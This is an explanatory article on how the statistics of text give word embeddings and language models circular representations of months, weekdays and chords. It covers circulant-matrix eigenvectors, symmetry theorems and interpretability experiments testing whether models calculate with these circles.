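| **Sep** | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Oct** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Nov** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Dec** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last number returning to the front. That makes the table a circulant matrix, and the eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are waves. To see why, number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December and give month m the value cos(30°m), a wave that goes round once a year. Multiplying the table by this list means taking each month's row, multiplying it entry by entry with the list and adding up. If c(d) is the score at interval d, the months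 d places before and after m together contribute

c(d)[cos 30°(m + d) + cos 30°(m − d)] = 2c(d) cos(30°d) × cos(30°m).

The last factor is the wave's value at m, and the rest is the same for every month. The table therefore multiplies the wave by a constant, its eigenvalue, which is about 14.9 here. The sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so the two form a pair. Faster waves also come in pairs, but their eigenvalues in this table are 2 or less.

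A word embedding represents each word by a list of numbers that a model learns from which words occur near which. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that popular embedding methods approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of the score table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The leading pair then places month m at

1.58 × (cos 30°m, sin 30°m),

so the twelve months lie 30 degrees apart on a circle.

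In real text, the scores fall roughly exponentially with the interval. From this, Karkada and colleagues derived that the wave with n cycles a year has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσn)²), where σ measures how slowly the scores fall. The slowest wave is always the largest, so a two-dimensional plot shows a circle. The faster waves bend the circle in further dimensions.

These predictions matched embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and the internal representations of Google's Gemma 2 2B. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the test with the months of the year, using a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. The interval between two months accounted on its own for 87 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the median step around the circle from one month to the next was 31 degrees.

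Exceptions to the symmetry also support the theory. The word embedding of "May", which is also a verb, lies out of place, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the axes of the circle. In Gemma, which can use context to separate the two meanings, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes the meaning clear. Years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve instead of a circle, with kinks at the two world wars, which come up unusually often in Wikipedia.

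### Erasing the month pairs

The circle remains when the month pairs carry no information. To test this, the researchers set all 144 scores between months to 0, the value for chance co-occurrence, and kept every other score. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but that would have been a larger change, since it would also have altered the scores between months and other words.

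With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors came close to the scores that the researchers had erased. The information must have come from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". A table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but a table with number words instead of the seasonal ones was not.

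To explain this, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year, t, as a hidden variable behind the text. Each seasonal word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at 0 and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

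where K(tᵢ − tⱼ) is the average of g(t − tᵢ)g(t − tⱼ). The score again depends only on an interval, but now for every pair of seasonal words.

The leading eigenvalues of this larger table grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but erasing a 12-by-12 block of scores between −2 and 2 shifts each eigenvalue by at most 24, however large the vocabulary. With enough seasonal words, the erasure barely changes the leading waves, so the months keep their positions on them.

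The symmetry of the month pairs is sufficient for a circle but not necessary, because the rest of the seasonal vocabulary has the same symmetry. The erasure test applies only to word embeddings. For Gemma, the evidence is only that the circle has the predicted shape, which is weaker than showing that the shape changes when the text changes.

### Chords instead of months

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theorem from cyclic shifts to any finite group and to continuous groups such as rotations of a sphere. If the scores are invariant under a group, the coordinates of the embedding are entries of the matrices in the group's irreducible representations. Networks also use these matrices to combine rearrangements.

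One example is the set of 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. Transposition moves every note by the same number of semitones, and inversion reflects the notes, turning major chords into minor ones. Together these operations form a group of 24 elements, in which the order of operations matters. For any two chords, exactly one element of the group takes the first to the second.

The researchers counted which chords occur within three places of each other in 371 chorales. Forcing the scores to obey the symmetry reduced 300 numbers to 19, which still accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the original scores. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The theorem predicts two circles in the same plane, one for major chords and one for minor chords. After a rotation to line up the axes, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine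 similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Neighbouring chords on the leading circle are a fifth (seven semitones) apart, so they don't follow the order of the piano keys. Each semitone turns a chord through 150 degrees, so a fifth turns it through 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. For the months, the slowest wave leads. Shifts by one to twelve steps act on the months and the major chords in the same way, so the symmetry can't determine which wave leads. That depends on which intervals are common in the text or the music.

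### Symmetric training targets

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and the correct predictions can be symmetric too. Suppose a project that starts on Monday finishes on Tuesday in 50 per cent of texts, on Wednesday in 30 per cent and on Thursday in 20 per cent. If starting a day later moves all three percentages a day later, the seven target distributions, one for each starting day, are shifts of one another.

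Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, proved in May 2026 that the best possible output layer inherits this symmetry. They simplify the model drastically:

- The theory keeps only a few related tokens and a few contexts, each with a fixed target distribution.
- Each context has a vector that training can set freely, as if the rest of the network could produce any vector at all.
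- A token's score in a context is the dot product of the context's vector and the token's output weights.
- Training minimises the usual prediction loss, subject to a limit on the sum of squares of the output weights and another on that of the context vectors. The best solution uses up both limits.

For the weekdays, the optimal scores form a circulant matrix, and so do the dot products between output vectors and those between context vectors. The proof takes any set of scores, shifts each context's scores to line up with Monday's, averages them, and shifts the average back to each context's position. This can't increase the loss, because the loss is a convex function of the scores and the averaged scores need no larger weights, so asymmetric scores can't do better than symmetric ones.

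The second result is about interchangeable tokens. If the target probabilities for three colours are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, in all six possible orders, the optimal output vectors for the colours have equal lengths and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The context vectors are symmetric under the same permutations. Du and colleagues found approximately these patterns in open-weight models, including a version of Mistral 7B.

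The simplified model treats context vectors as free parameters, which limits what the theorem can explain. The model has vectors only for its training contexts and no rule for making new ones, so it makes no predictions about unseen contexts. A real network computes its vectors from text, so it produces one even for a sentence it has never seen.

### Does the model calculate with the circle?

A model that represents the months as a circle could find the month four months after November by adding angles. If January is at 0 degrees, November is at 300 degrees. Adding 120 degrees for four months gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of March. Small networks trained on modular addition do combine angles in this way. But the statistics of text would produce the circle even if the model never answered a calendar question, so finding the circle doesn't show that the model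 calculates with it. To test that, researchers have to change the model's internal vectors and observe how its answers change.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and included early interventions on them. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Haim and McNamee replaced one month with another inside three models by adding the difference between the two months' average vectors. Changing the vector at the month named in the question shifted the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while in the last third only changes at the final token did. The models clearly use these vectors, but the result doesn't show that they use the circular arrangement, because adding a difference between averages would work for months in any arrangement.

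The best evidence for the circle comes from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026). Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues drew a smooth closed curve through the average vectors for the seven possible answers in layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the vector along the curve took the model's answer through the days in order. Moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, and the output probabilities strayed almost three times as far from those the model normally produces. Months gave similar results.

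By layer 28, however, the model has almost finished its computation. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (October 2026) moved the weekday vector along a similar curve in layer 2 and found that the output changed in steps, barely moving near each of the seven days and changing quickly in between. The space between two days didn't represent the time of day either. Moving a vector halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted time by at most about a minute, while an equally large change in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. These results count against a continuous circle, but they don't rule out calculation by rotation, because adding whole days needs only seven points.

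*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) tested the calculation itself, also on Llama 3.1 8B. It found that the model first adds ordinary numbers and then converts the result to a month. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The main evidence comes from copying part of the model's internal state in layer 18 from one question to another. When the sum from "6 + 8 =" was copied into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction made an addition problem produce 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both stand for September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

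Layer 18 contains circles, but their periods include 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. Only 28 of the layer's neurons perform most of the computation, and the same neurons are used for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

The errors fit this account. For intervals of up to a year, the model answered 82 per cent of month questions correctly, and most of its mistakes came when the answer passed December. If the model were rotating around a circle of months, passing December would be no harder than any other step. Even when the model gave the wrong month, the copied state often contained the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October", so the error arose in converting the sum to a month. On these questions the model lacks the shift symmetry that the text and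 its own month vectors have.

Feucht and colleagues studied one small model from 2024 and tested it only on questions that count forwards. They did not work out how the model turns the sum 15 into March. At the final token, where the model forms its answer, a circle of months appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition, so the circle may play a part in that conversion.
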